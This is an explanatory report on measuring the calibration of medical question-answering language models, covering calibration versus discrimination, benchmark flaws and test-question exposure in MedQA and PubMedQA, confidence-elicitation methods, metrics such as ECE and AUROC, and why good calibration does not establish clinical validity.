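# Calibration of medical question-answering models, and why it does not establish clinical validity

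## What do calibration, domain transfer and clinical validity mean?

A medical question-answering model is a computer program, today usually a large language model, that answers questions about medicine. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers. Two common benchmarks are MedQA, which has multiple-choice questions in the style of the United States medical licensing examination, and PubMedQA, which has yes, no or maybe questions about the abstracts of research papers. Scores on MedQA are now high. She, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, ran five large models on 200 MedQA questions, and four of the five got more than 90% right.

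A doctor cannot tell from a model's high score which of its answers are wrong. To judge that, the doctor needs a degree of confidence attached to each answer, and a growing body of research tests whether medical models' confidence can be trusted. Showing that a model is well calibrated takes different evidence from showing that it is reliable for patients, though the two claims are easily confused. Distinguishing them requires a few terms from statistics and from the evaluation of medical tests.

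### A choice with a probability attached

A language model computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. When the prompt lists answer options under the letters A to E and asks for a letter, those five letters are among the possible continuations. In *MedJev*, Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026) take the scores that their model, an open one small enough to run on a laptop, computes for the option letters and convert them into probabilities that add up to 1. If C gets 0.72, A gets 0.15 and the other letters share the rest, the model's answer is C and its confidence is 72%. Confidence here always means the probability that a model assigns to its own answer or label being correct. Researchers can also obtain it in other ways, such as by asking the model for a figure.

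A model labels a clinical note in the same way. Lee and colleagues gave their model the record a nurse takes when a patient arrives in the emergency department, along with six ways the visit could end (discharge home, admission, transfer, leaving early, death, something else), and read off a probability for each. When there are only two labels, their probabilities add up to 100%, so a 31% probability of death is 69% confidence in the label "will survive".

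Whoever writes an exam question decides which option is correct, but the correct label for a patient comes from what happened afterwards or from a person who read the chart.

### Calibration and discrimination

A question-answering model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Medical statisticians use the word in the same sense for predicted risks. *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice* gives the example of patients whose predicted risk of an event is 30%. If the model is well calibrated, 30% of them have the event.

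Discrimination is how well a model's confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the scores' actual values. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Two models can be equally accurate but differ in calibration. Suppose two models each answer the same 100 questions and get 70 right. Model A gives 99% confidence for every answer. Model B gives 90% confidence for 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 40% for the other 40, of which 16 are right. Only Model B's confidence figures help a user decide which answers to check. In the lower two rows of the table, only the confidence figures change.

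| Model | Confidence | Right answers | Calibrated? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% on all 100 | 70 | No | 0.50 |
| B | 90% on 60, 40% on 40 | 54 and 16 | Yes | 0.79 |
| A with lower figures | 70% on all 100 | 70 | Yes | 0.50 |
| B with higher figures | 99% on 60, 80% on 40 | 54 and 16 | No | 0.79 |

With lower confidence scores, Model A is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding errors. Raising Model B's scores doesn't change how well it ranks its answers, but the scores then greatly overstate how likely those answers are to be correct.

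Real models come close to both versions of Model A. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Mariya (2026) tested two small open models on medical exam questions. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave answers with more than 99% confidence to 68.9% of the English questions, and 65.6% of those answers were right. The other, an Arabic-centred model called Jais, had much smaller calibration errors after Mariya rescaled its confidence, averaging about 4 percentage points in each language. The errors were small because the confidence for nearly every answer was now close to the model's overall accuracy. The AUROC was 0.60 in English and 0.58 in Arabic, so the confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

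A highly accurate model can still state confidence that barely separates its right answers from its wrong ones. In the test by She and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 96% of 200 MedQA questions correctly, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.542, where 0.5 is chance. That figure is rough because the model gave only eight wrong answers.

The literature uses the word "calibrated" loosely. She et al. describe a model's confidence on MedQA as "well calibrated" because its AUROC is 0.781, but AUROC measures discrimination. *OmniMed-Jev (2026)*, a paper on models that read medical images, explains that any rescaling of confidence that preserves its order leaves the AUROC unchanged, so an AUROC cannot show whether a model is calibrated. The distinction has practical consequences in clinical prediction, where estimated risks can be too high for every patient, with or without the event,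 even when discrimination is good (Van Calster et al., 2019, *Calibration*).

Whether a clinic needs calibrated confidence scores or only well-ranked ones depends on how it uses them. One use is abstention, in which the software withholds an answer when its confidence is too low and passes the case to a person. If it sends the least confident tenth of cases to a doctor, good ranking is enough. If it releases every answer with confidence above 95%, the clinic is accepting an error rate of up to 5% among those answers, and can rely on that limit only if the scores are calibrated. A doctor who weighs the risk of a missed heart attack against the burden of further tests also needs calibrated scores.

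Calibration also depends on the set of questions, so a claim that a model is calibrated is incomplete unless it specifies them. For example, a model that assigns 80% confidence to every answer, and is right on 95% of cardiology questions and 65% of dermatology questions, is calibrated on an equal mix of the two but not on either subject alone.

### Domain transfer

Domain transfer refers to whether a property measured on one kind of data also holds on another. The new data may be harder, be written in another language or genre (a discharge summary instead of an exam vignette), or describe different patients. A model computes its confidence from the input text, and this computation does not guarantee that confidence will fall when accuracy does. If the model still reports 80% confidence on new data where its accuracy has dropped from 80% to 50%, the original measurement will not show the error.

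Accuracy, discrimination and calibration can each transfer to a new domain or fail to. She et al. tested Qwen2.5-32B, a mid-sized open model, on MedQA and on MedXpertQA, a benchmark of specialist questions with ten options each. Accuracy fell from 72.2% on MedQA to 14.8% on MedXpertQA, and the AUROC of the model's confidence fell from 0.781 to 0.506, which is about chance. This is an extreme case, because the model was not far from guessing, which would get 10% right. A stronger model, Qwen3.7-Plus, still got 57.5% right on a sample of the specialist questions, but the AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.869 to 0.614, a slightly smaller but still large drop.

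### Clinical validity and clinical utility

The term "clinical validity" comes from genetic testing. Around 2000, laboratories were developing tests faster than anyone could determine how the results were useful, so the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention supported a project to organize the evidence. The project was called ACCE, after analytic validity, clinical validity, clinical utility, and the ethical, legal and social implications of a test. The National Academies' *An Evidence Framework for Genetic Testing* (2017) treats the first three as separate measures.

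- **Analytic validity** is how accurately and reliably the test detects the genetic variant in a sample.
- **Clinical validity** is how accurately and reliably it identifies or predicts the patient's disorder.
- **Clinical utility** is evidence that using the test improves outcomes and adds value over managing patients without it.

A genetic test can detect a variant without error even if only some carriers ever fall ill. Such a test has excellent analytic validity but limited clinical validity. If doctors can do nothing for the carriers who fall ill, its clinical utility is also doubtful.

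Clinical validity depends on prevalence, the share of people in the population who have the condition. For example, a test might detect 90% of the people with a disease and clear 90% of those without it. In a specialist clinic where 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease, it flags 180 of them and 80 people without it, so 69% of its positive results are right. In a screening programme where 10 of 1,000 people have the disease, the same test flags 9 of them and 99 people without it, so only 8% of its positive results are right. For this reason, *Introduction to ACCE* puts the disorder and the setting at the centre of the scheme, and evaluation begins only once both are clear. A general medical question-answering model is not tied to a specific disorder or setting.

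Regulators extended the scheme to software. In *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2017), the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of national authorities, asks for three kinds of evidence. Valid clinical association means that the software's kind of output has an established link to the condition. Analytical validation means that the software correctly processes its input into accurate, reliable and precise output. Clinical validation means that using the output achieves the intended purpose in the target population, "in the context of clinical care".

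IMDRF's clinical validation includes a positive effect on health, so it covers much of what the National Academies call clinical utility. The narrower genetic-testing terms are more useful for judging confidence, because a probability can be right for a group of patients without helping them. In this report, clinical validity means how accurately an output identifies or predicts a patient's condition or need in the population and setting where a clinic will use it. Clinical utility means whether using the output improves care or outcomes.

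The US Food and Drug Administration issued the 2017 document as its own guidance in December 2017 and withdrew that guidance on 7 January 2026, according to *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026), by the law firm Sheppard Mullin. A draft on diagnostic tests from IMDRF (2026) still makes the same division, with separate headings for scientific validity, analytical performance and clinical performance.

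A MedQA result is closest to analytical validation, because it shows how often the software's output matches the answer key. Even that comparison is generous, since the inputs are exam questions, and whether an exam measures clinical ability (its construct validity) is a separate issue. IMDRF lets a manufacturer rely on studies of a different intended use, but only if the manufacturer can justify the extrapolation. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) applies much the same standard to language models. It argues that correct benchmark answers are not sufficient for clinical use, and that an evaluation should show that a system is sufficient for a defined purpose and scope.

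### Four claims

With these terms it is possible to pull apart four claims that people often run together:

1. The model is calibrated on MedQA. Testing this takes MedQA questions and their answer key.
2. It stays calibrated on other medical text. This takes labelled examples of the other text.
3. Its confidence is right for the patients of a given clinic. This takes records and outcomes from that clinic, or from one very like it.
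4. Using it improves care. This takes a comparison of care with the model and care without it.

**From MedQA to other medical text.** In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) trained a model to estimate, before answering, how likely it was to reach the right diagnosis from the evidence at hand. Training on MedQA cases worked well on MedQA. On real emergency admissions, however, the trained model's estimates had a larger squared error than the untrained model's (0.167 against 0.124), although they ranked cases better (an AUROC of 0.746 against 0.689). The model was underconfident on the hospital cases because it got far more of them right, perhaps partly because it only had to choose among four diseases, while its confidence stayed near the lower success rate it had learned from MedQA. Training on the hospital cases and testing on MedQA made the model overconfident.

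The MedJev model of Lee and colleagues was much better calibrated on medical text than on hospital patients. Its average calibration error was about 4 percentage points on MedQA and 6 on a set of published diagnostic vignettes, some of which overlap with MedQA. When Lee and colleagues used it to estimate the probability that hospital patients would die during their stay, the average prediction was 31.2%, but only 2.6% of the patients died. Its discrimination was still excellent (AUROC 0.926), meaning that it usually gave higher probabilities to patients who died than to patients who survived.

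About 50 labelled admissions were enough to reduce the average error from about 29 percentage points to about 3, so poor calibration in a new setting does not necessarily rule out a model. But the correction is specific to the population the labels came from. In a hospice, where most patients die, the corrected probabilities would be far too low.

A correct probability may not improve care. *Introduction to ACCE* notes that testing for a disorder may not be warranted if no intervention exists, however accurate the test. Software may likewise add little on a ward where doctors have already identified the patients it flags. Where a correct probability could change a decision, someone still has to choose the threshold at which to act, and a bad threshold can send many healthy people for scans or surgery. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores*, which covers appendicitis in children,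 treats calibration, the choice of threshold, net benefit (the benefit of true positives minus the harm of false positives) and the clinical consequences as four separate matters. It adds that studies of appendicitis models seldom report the analysis needed to show net benefit.

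## What do MedQA and PubMedQA contain, and what can they still measure?

A calibration test on a benchmark needs only the questions and their answer key, so its result depends on the quality of both. The best models got 68% of questions right on PubMedQA at its release in 2019 and 37% on MedQA at its release in 2020. Models now do so well on MedQA that the small number of errors they make, and the flaws in the answer key, limit what a calibration test can show.

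### MedQA

Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, built MedQA from websites where medical students practise for exams. Its 12,723 English questions come from three question banks (Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio) and mix real exam questions with mock ones, all free to read online. A "MedQA score" usually means the share of the 1,273 test-set questions that a model answers correctly. To stay within fair use, the team randomly deleted one wrong option from each question, leaving four, so a blind guess is right 25% of the time.

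Nearly all MedQA questions describe a patient. Of 100 that Jin and colleagues sampled, 98 did, and the other 2 asked for a bare fact. One question describes a 27-year-old man who has had pain on urinating for three days. He uses condoms with his girlfriend but had unprotected sex with someone else on a recent trip. His urine contains white blood cells, but no bacteria grow from it in the laboratory. The options for the cause are chlamydia, lupus, tuberculosis and syphilis, and the answer marked correct is chlamydia.

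An answer is "correct" if it matches the option the question bank marked as best. If a model gives chlamydia 90% confidence, it assigns a 90% probability to chlamydia being the marked option, given that one of the four must be. A doctor seeing the same man has no list of four causes and has to think to ask whether he has travelled.

### PubMedQA

PubMed is a search engine for biomedical papers, many of which have a question as their title. *PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) turned such papers into test items. The model is given the title and the abstract without its conclusion, and answers yes, no or maybe. In one item, the question is whether taking statins before coronary bypass surgery reduces atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) afterwards. The answer is yes, as the abstract reports that 16% of the patients on statins developed it, against 33% of the others.

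Two medical students labelled 1,000 PubMedQA items, 500 of which form the test set. Only one of the students read the paper's conclusion before choosing a label. They discussed any disagreements and dropped the items they could not agree on. The final labels are 55.2% yes, 33.8% no and 11.0% maybe, so a program that always answered yes with 55% confidence would score 55.2% and be almost perfectly calibrated without reading anything.

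The students used "maybe" when a paper found that the answer was yes under some conditions and no under others, or when the title asked about several treatments and only some of them worked. The label describes a mixed finding rather than doubt about the answer, so a model that cannot tell whether a paper's answer is yes or no should split its confidence between those two labels.

A PubMedQA label records a paper's conclusion, not a patient's outcome. The students chose "yes" for a treatment if the study found a significant difference between the groups, even though some patients would not benefit. If a larger trial later found that statins made no difference, the label would still be "yes". A model's 95% confidence in "yes" therefore does not mean there is a 95% chance that the drug works, let alone that it will work for the next patient. *Questioning Our Questions* (Kim and Yoon, 2025)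 considers PubMedQA closer to summarising research than to clinical reasoning, and found that its scores track clinical performance less closely than MedQA scores do.

In PubMedQA, the student who could not see the conclusions matched the final label 78.0% of the time, compared with 90.4% for the student who could. The 78.0% is one medical student's score against labels that student helped to set, though later papers often quote it as expert performance.

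### MedMCQA and MedXpertQA

*MedMCQA* (2022) often appears alongside MedQA and PubMedQA. It has about 194,000 questions from Indian medical entrance exams, covering 21 subjects. Many ask for a single fact. The answers to its official test set are not public, so researchers usually report results on its validation questions.

Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025) designed *MedXpertQA* to be a harder set. They began with 37,543 questions from licensing exams, specialist board exams and other sources. They discarded those that were too easy for people or for models, had language models reword the rest in case the originals had leaked into training data, and had physicians check the result. The text part has 2,450 test questions.

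To build MedXpertQA, Zuo and colleagues removed any question that one of their weaker models answered correctly in all four attempts, and kept those that all their models got wrong. This removes many confident correct answers but keeps the confident wrong ones. Models similar to those used for filtering will therefore probably look more overconfident on MedXpertQA than on the exams its questions came from.

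### Scores in late 2026

In September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal ran 14 current models on several of these benchmarks for *From Small to Large*. The table shows the best score on each benchmark and how many questions the top-scoring model got wrong.

| Benchmark | Questions used | Best score | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 94.7% | 68 |
| MedMCQA | 1,000 | 83.8% | 162 |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 81.6% | 92 |

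A month later, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol Low scored 96.86% on MedQA, with 40 wrong answers, according to *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026).

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) describes both MedQA and PubMedQA as near their ceiling and no longer able to separate the leading models. The September results support the second claim, since the 95% confidence intervals of the top four models overlapped on every benchmark. The best MedQA score rose from about 90% in 2023 to nearly 97%, leaving little room for improvement. On PubMedQA, however, GPT-4 scored 81.2% in 2023 and the best model in September 2026 scored only 81.6%. Even the student who had read the conclusions disagreed with the final label on almost a tenth of the items, so disagreement about labels probably explains part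 of the remaining gap.

### Too few wrong answers

A model with near-perfect accuracy can easily have a small calibration error. If it assigns 100% confidence to every answer and is right 96% of the time, its calibration error is only 4 percentage points. On questions it answered correctly 60% of the time, the same confidence would give an error of 40 points. A small calibration error on MedQA is therefore weak evidence that a strong model assigns lower confidence to its wrong answers.

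Discrimination is a better test of that, but it compares wrong answers with right ones, and there are few wrong answers. At 96% accuracy, a model gets about 51 of the 1,273 MedQA questions wrong. On a sample of 200, which some studies use to save money, it gets 8 wrong.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's AUROC of 0.542, mentioned earlier, was calculated with only eight wrong answers. By a standard approximation, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.74, so the model's confidence could be worse than chance at finding errors or fairly good at it. With 51 wrong answers, the same AUROC would have an interval of about 0.46 to 0.62, which is narrow enough to rule out good discrimination but not to compare two similar models.

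The share of a model's errors made with high confidence is just as uncertain. If a model assigns more than 90% confidence to 4 of its 8 wrong answers, the true share could be anywhere from 16% to 84%. If it does so for about half of 51 wrong answers, the range is still roughly 36% to 64%.

A very accurate model may also give few answers with middling confidence. If only 30 answers have about 70% confidence, the margin of error on their accuracy is about 16 points either way, so the test can hardly show whether the model is right 70% of the time at that confidence. Collecting 200 wrong answers from a model that is 96% accurate would take 5,000 questions, about four times the MedQA test set.

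Studies of why models fail also have few errors to examine. *Medical reasoning in LLMs* analyses DeepSeek R1's reasoning errors on 100 MedQA questions, but the model got 93 right, which left seven cases to study.

### Errors in the answer key

Some of the remaining answers marked wrong may be correct. For *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), which introduced Google's Med-Gemini models, at least three US physicians re-examined each question in the MedQA test set. The researchers then repeatedly sampled three of the physicians' votes on each question and counted it as flawed if all three agreed that it was. On average, 3.8% of the questions lacked necessary information, such as a figure, 2.9% probably had the wrong answer in the key, and 0.7% had more than one defensible answer. In total, about 94 of the 1,273 questions were flawed.

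The 94 flawed questions thus outnumber the 51 errors that a model with 96% accuracy makes, and are more than twice the 40 errors of GPT-6.1 Sol Low. The count also depends on how strict the vote is. When the researchers used a majority vote instead of a unanimous one, they discarded up to 20.9% of the questions, or about 266.

Flawed questions account for only some of the models' remaining errors. Med-Gemini scored 91.1% on the full test set, which is about 113 errors, and 91.8% after the researchers removed the questions unanimously judged flawed. Those scores imply that only about 16 of the 113 errors were on flawed questions. The model's error rate on those questions was about twice its rate on the rest, but it still gave the key's answer to roughly four out of five of them. Some were perhaps answerable without the missing figure, and on others the model may have been marked right for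 an answer that physicians reject.

The wrong keys matter more for the best current models. The physicians judged the key wrong on about 37 questions. If they were right about all of them, a model that always gave the medically correct answer would score about 97.1%, barely above the best score in October. A model could score higher only by giving some of the key's wrong answers.

A wrong answer key also distorts the measurement of confidence, because a model that is confident in the correct answer appears overconfident. With only 40 or 50 errors in total, a dozen such cases would change the result considerably. Questions with missing information can instead make a model's confidence measure look better. Med-Gemini's answers varied more between attempts on the flawed questions, so a model can get a higher AUROC partly by assigning low confidence to them. Low confidence is appropriate on those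 questions, but it does not show that the model is less confident where its medical knowledge is weak.

Other checks also indicate that MedQA's answer key is imperfect, though they don't give an error rate for the whole test. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had clinicians answer 319 MedQA questions on which a model had done badly. On 97 of them, neither of two clinicians gave the key's answer. Questions chosen for poor model performance will have far more flaws than usual, and clinicians make mistakes too. In *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), a practising physician also found malformed or unanswerable items in MedMCQA and PubMedQA.

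### Exposure to the test questions

MedQA's questions were on public websites before the dataset existed, and copies of the dataset are now widespread. Training a language model raises the probability it assigns to its training text, so if that text includes a test question followed by its answer, the model becomes more likely to choose that answer and more confident in it.

A model that has seen some of the test questions can appear well calibrated on the benchmark, because it is both more confident and more accurate on those questions. Suppose a model has seen 400 of 1,000 test questions and answers those with 99% confidence and 99% accuracy. On the other 600, its confidence is 90% and its accuracy is 80%. The model is overconfident by 6 percentage points over the whole test, but by 10 on new questions.

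Models can memorise benchmarks. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned (given further training) on medical question sets could reproduce 14% to 21% of answer options that the researchers had removed. This evidence is direct because the researchers knew what the models had been trained on. For most commercial models, nobody outside the company knows this, so any evidence of memorisation has to be indirect.

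Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the answer options and asked it to write the question they belonged to. A second model judged whether that question matched the original. The two best models, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, reconstructed about a quarter of the questions, and the weakest reconstructed 9%. On average, models scored 7.4 points higher on the questions they reconstructed than on the rest.

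A model may be able to reconstruct a question it has never seen. One MedQA question has "mutation in SOD1" and "mutation in SMN1" among its options. Both genes are linked to diseases that waste the muscles, so a well-informed model could guess what sort of patient the question describes. Easy questions may also be easier to reconstruct, so a model could be more accurate on the questions it can reconstruct even if it had seen none of them before.

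Two further results suggest that memory does not account for most of the scores. For every model, the largest group of questions was the ones it answered correctly but could not reconstruct. When only the larger of a company's two models answered correctly, that model could reconstruct the question less often than usual. Neither result is conclusive, because recognising a question and recalling its answer is easier than rebuilding the question from its options.

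Newer questions do not clearly offer a cleaner test. All 14 models scored 5.5 to 16.2 points lower on MedBullets, a set of questions posted online since April 2022, than on MedQA. But MedBullets draws on later stages of the licensing exam and may be harder for that reason. The best models could also reconstruct its questions about as often as the older ones.

Exposure probably adds something to MedQA scores, but these experiments do not show how much. They measured accuracy, not confidence, so the effect on calibration is still unknown. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 56 medical benchmarks in *Beyond the Leaderboard* and found that 49 did not address exposure.

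### Where the benchmarks are still useful

MedQA remains informative about weaker models, which matter because hospitals that cannot send patient data elsewhere may need a model small enough to run themselves. In the September tests, Llama 3.1 8B got 414 of the MedQA questions wrong and Ministral 8B got 288 wrong. Those are easily enough errors to measure how well the models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and mistakes in the answer key account for a much smaller share of them than they do for stronger models. MedQA is becoming less informative even about small models, since Qwen 3.5 9B got only 103 wrong.

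MedQA can still reveal large calibration errors in the strongest models. If a model answers 96% of questions correctly but its confidence averages 70%, it is badly underconfident, and neither chance nor a few dozen flawed questions could explain the gap.

PubMedQA yields more errors than MedQA, 92 for the best model in September, from fewer than half as many questions. A calibration test on it measures whether a model's confidence matches how often two medical students would agree with its reading of an abstract. This is close to what software must do when it sorts papers for a literature review.

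## How is a model's confidence obtained and its calibration measured?

Measuring calibration requires a confidence score for each answer and a way to tell whether the answer is correct. On a multiple-choice benchmark, researchers check each answer against the answer key. The confidence score can be the probability the model assigns to its answer, the confidence level it gives when prompted for one, or the share of repeated runs that produce the same answer. These methods often give different scores for the same answer.

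### Token probability

For MedJev, Lee and colleagues converted the model's scores for the option letters into probabilities that add up to 1. Each letter is a token, a word or piece of a word that the model processes as a unit. For example, C might have a probability of 0.54, A 0.12, B 0.06 and D 0.03. These add up to only 0.75 because the other 0.25 is spread across other ways of starting the reply, such as "The". Dividing each probability by 0.75 makes the four add up to 1 and raises the confidence in C to 0.72.

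Some studies skip the division and use the letter's raw probability, which would be 0.54 in the example above. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, put 2,522 MedQA questions to nine models and used the raw probability because it is the simplest figure for a user to get. The raw and divided probabilities are close only when the model almost always replies with a letter.

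Token probabilities take almost no extra computation to obtain, since the model calculates them anyway, but a tester needs either the model's weights or a commercial service that returns the probabilities. In 2024, Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini because the services for those models did not return them. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers cannot request token probabilities when a model reasons before answering, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason first. Outsiders therefore cannot test the token probabilities of GPT-6.1 Sol, the model with the 96.86% MedQA score.

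Where the probability of the answer letter is available, written reasoning also makes it less informative. The model usually reaches an answer in its reasoning before it writes the letter, so it assigns that letter a probability close to 1 even if the reasoning is wrong.

Later stages of training can distort token probabilities too. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) notes that models trained only to predict text are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Training them to follow instructions and please human raters makes calibration worse, even when accuracy improves.

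The most probable letter can differ from the answer a user would see. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, tested the smaller version of MedGemma, Google's open medical model, on 4,183 MedMCQA questions. The model scored 47.6% when software extracted the letter from its written reply and 51.8% when they took the letter with the highest probability. Researchers who take answers from the text and confidence from the probabilities have to check that both refer to the same option.

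### Stated confidence

A tester can ask the model how sure it is. Bentegeac and colleagues asked for an answer letter and a confidence rating from 0 to 100 in the same reply. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2025) had the model answer first, then showed it the question and its answer again and asked it to rate its certainty.

Asking a model to state its confidence works with any chatbot and takes little extra computation. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, a study of questions about medical images, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) counted about 26 tokens for a short answer with a confidence figure, against 3 for the answer alone. A two-step version took about 163 tokens.

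One weakness is that models express confidence in only a few round figures. All nine models in the study by Bentegeac and colleagues gave mostly multiples of 5 above 80, whether or not their answers were right. If nearly every answer has 90% or 95% confidence, those figures are little help in ranking the answers.

A model's measured confidence also depends on how the tester asks for it. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen models for their confidence as a number, as one of five phrases, and as a choice between answering and passing. The rank correlations between these formats ran from −0.07 to 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement. Answers with high confidence in one format therefore had little or no tendency to have high confidence in another, which suggests that the formats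 don't measure the same thing.

In the answer-or-pass format, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass scored 0. With probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − 2(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive only if *p* is above two thirds. A model with 90% confidence should therefore always answer. But the models passed 26.8% of the time on questions where they had reported confidence of 90 or more. The questions covered general knowledge and mathematics. Larger models may be more consistent.

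Two-step prompts also introduce bias. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that models trained to follow instructions are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's.

### Sampling agreement and semantic entropy

Sampling agreement relies on the randomness in how a model generates text. If a tester asks the same question ten times and seven of the answers are C, the model's confidence in C is 70%. Temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, has to be above zero, or nearly all the answers will be identical.

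Semantic entropy also takes into account how the remaining answers are spread. The tester groups the answers by meaning (for multiple choice, by option), finds the share *p* of each group, and computes

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

The result is 0 if every answer is the same and rises as the answers become more spread out across the options. Seven answers of C and three of A give 0.61. Seven of C and one each of A, B and D give 0.94, although 70% of the answers are C in both cases.

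A study that uses entropy has to convert it before measuring calibration, because entropy is not a probability. One way is to divide the entropy by its maximum, ln 4 for four options, and subtract the result from 1. The seven-three split then gets a confidence of 0.56 instead of 0.70, so part of any calibration error can come from the conversion.

Both methods need only the model's text, though some variants also weight the answers by token probability. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compares 27 ways of estimating confidence. Thirteen are based on sampling, and five of those need access to the model's internals.

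The number of tokens needed to estimate confidence by sampling depends on how much the model writes. Byun and colleagues found that a reliable estimate took at least ten samples. Ten bare answers took about 29 tokens in total, hardly more than asking for a confidence figure once, but ten samples took about 1,460 tokens when the model wrote out its reasoning each time.

When confidence is measured as agreement among ten sampled answers, it can only change in steps of 10 percentage points. A more serious problem is that a model with a systematic error gives the same wrong answer every time, so its measured confidence is 100%.

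### Why free text is harder

When a question has no answer options, there is no short list of answers to divide probability among, and each of the three methods becomes harder to use or check.

The probability of a written answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it falls with length. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 5-token answer has a probability of 0.59 and a 20-token answer 0.12. Researchers often correct for this by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.9 for both answers. But the mean still reflects uncertainty about the phrasing as well as the diagnosis. For example, a model that assigns almost all its probability to one diagnosis may still split it between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction".

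Even on a multiple-choice test, a confidence measure that includes the words around the answer letter can be worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. For Llama 3.1-70B, Bentegeac and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.84 using the probability of the letter alone and 0.77 using a measure based on every token in the reply.

Sampling agreement depends on deciding which answers mean the same thing. Another language model usually does this, and its mistakes affect the confidence figure. For example, merging "pneumonia" and "bacterial pneumonia" into one answer gives higher agreement than counting them separately, though their treatment may differ.

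A model can state its confidence in a free-text answer as easily as in a multiple-choice answer, but the free-text answer is harder to grade. Calibration measures require each answer to be marked right or wrong, and a free-text answer can name the right disease and the wrong drug. A clinician or a second model has to decide how to mark it, and a stricter grader will make the same model look more overconfident.

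### Expected calibration error and the reliability diagram

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 with 0.95 confidence and 40 with 0.65 confidence. It gets 48 of the first group right and 24 of the second, so its overall accuracy is 72%.

Expected calibration error (ECE) starts by sorting the answers into groups of similar confidence, known as bins. It then takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

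$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

Here *M* is the number of bins, *n* the number of answers in a bin and *N* the total number of answers. In the example, 80% of the answers in the first group are correct at 95% confidence, a gap of 0.15. In the second group, 60% are correct at 65% confidence, a gap of 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

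A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's points all lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The example's two points, (0.95, 0.80) and (0.65, 0.60), are both below the diagonal.

The diagram shows at which confidence levels the model is overconfident or underconfident, which a single number cannot show. It can mislead if it doesn't show how many answers each point represents, because a point based on five answers may be far from the diagonal by chance. Ghosh and colleagues left out points based on fewer than ten answers.

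### The Brier score and AUROC

The Brier score needs no bins. It compares each confidence figure *p* with the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and averages the squared differences:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. At 0.95 confidence, a right answer adds 0.0025 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.9025. The sum over the 100 answers is 20.65, so the Brier score is about 0.207. The 12 wrong answers given with 0.95 confidence contribute more than half of the sum.

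AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(p_{\text{right}} > p_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(p_{\text{right}} = p_{\text{wrong}})$$

Pairing each of the 72 right answers with each of the 28 wrong ones gives 2,016 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 768 pairs, the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 288, and the two are tied in 960. Counting each tie as half gives (768 + 480) / 2,016, or about 0.62.

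How ties are treated matters most for stated confidence, because it takes only a few round values. In this example, software that gave no credit for ties would calculate an AUROC of 0.38, which would appear worse than chance.

### How a low ECE can accompany useless confidence

The next table keeps the same 100 answers and changes only the confidence figures.

| Confidence given | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
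|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 on 60 answers, 0.65 on 40 | 0.11 | 0.207 | 0.62 |
| 0.72 on all 100 | 0 | 0.202 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 on 60 answers, 0.60 on 40 | 0 | 0.192 | 0.62 |

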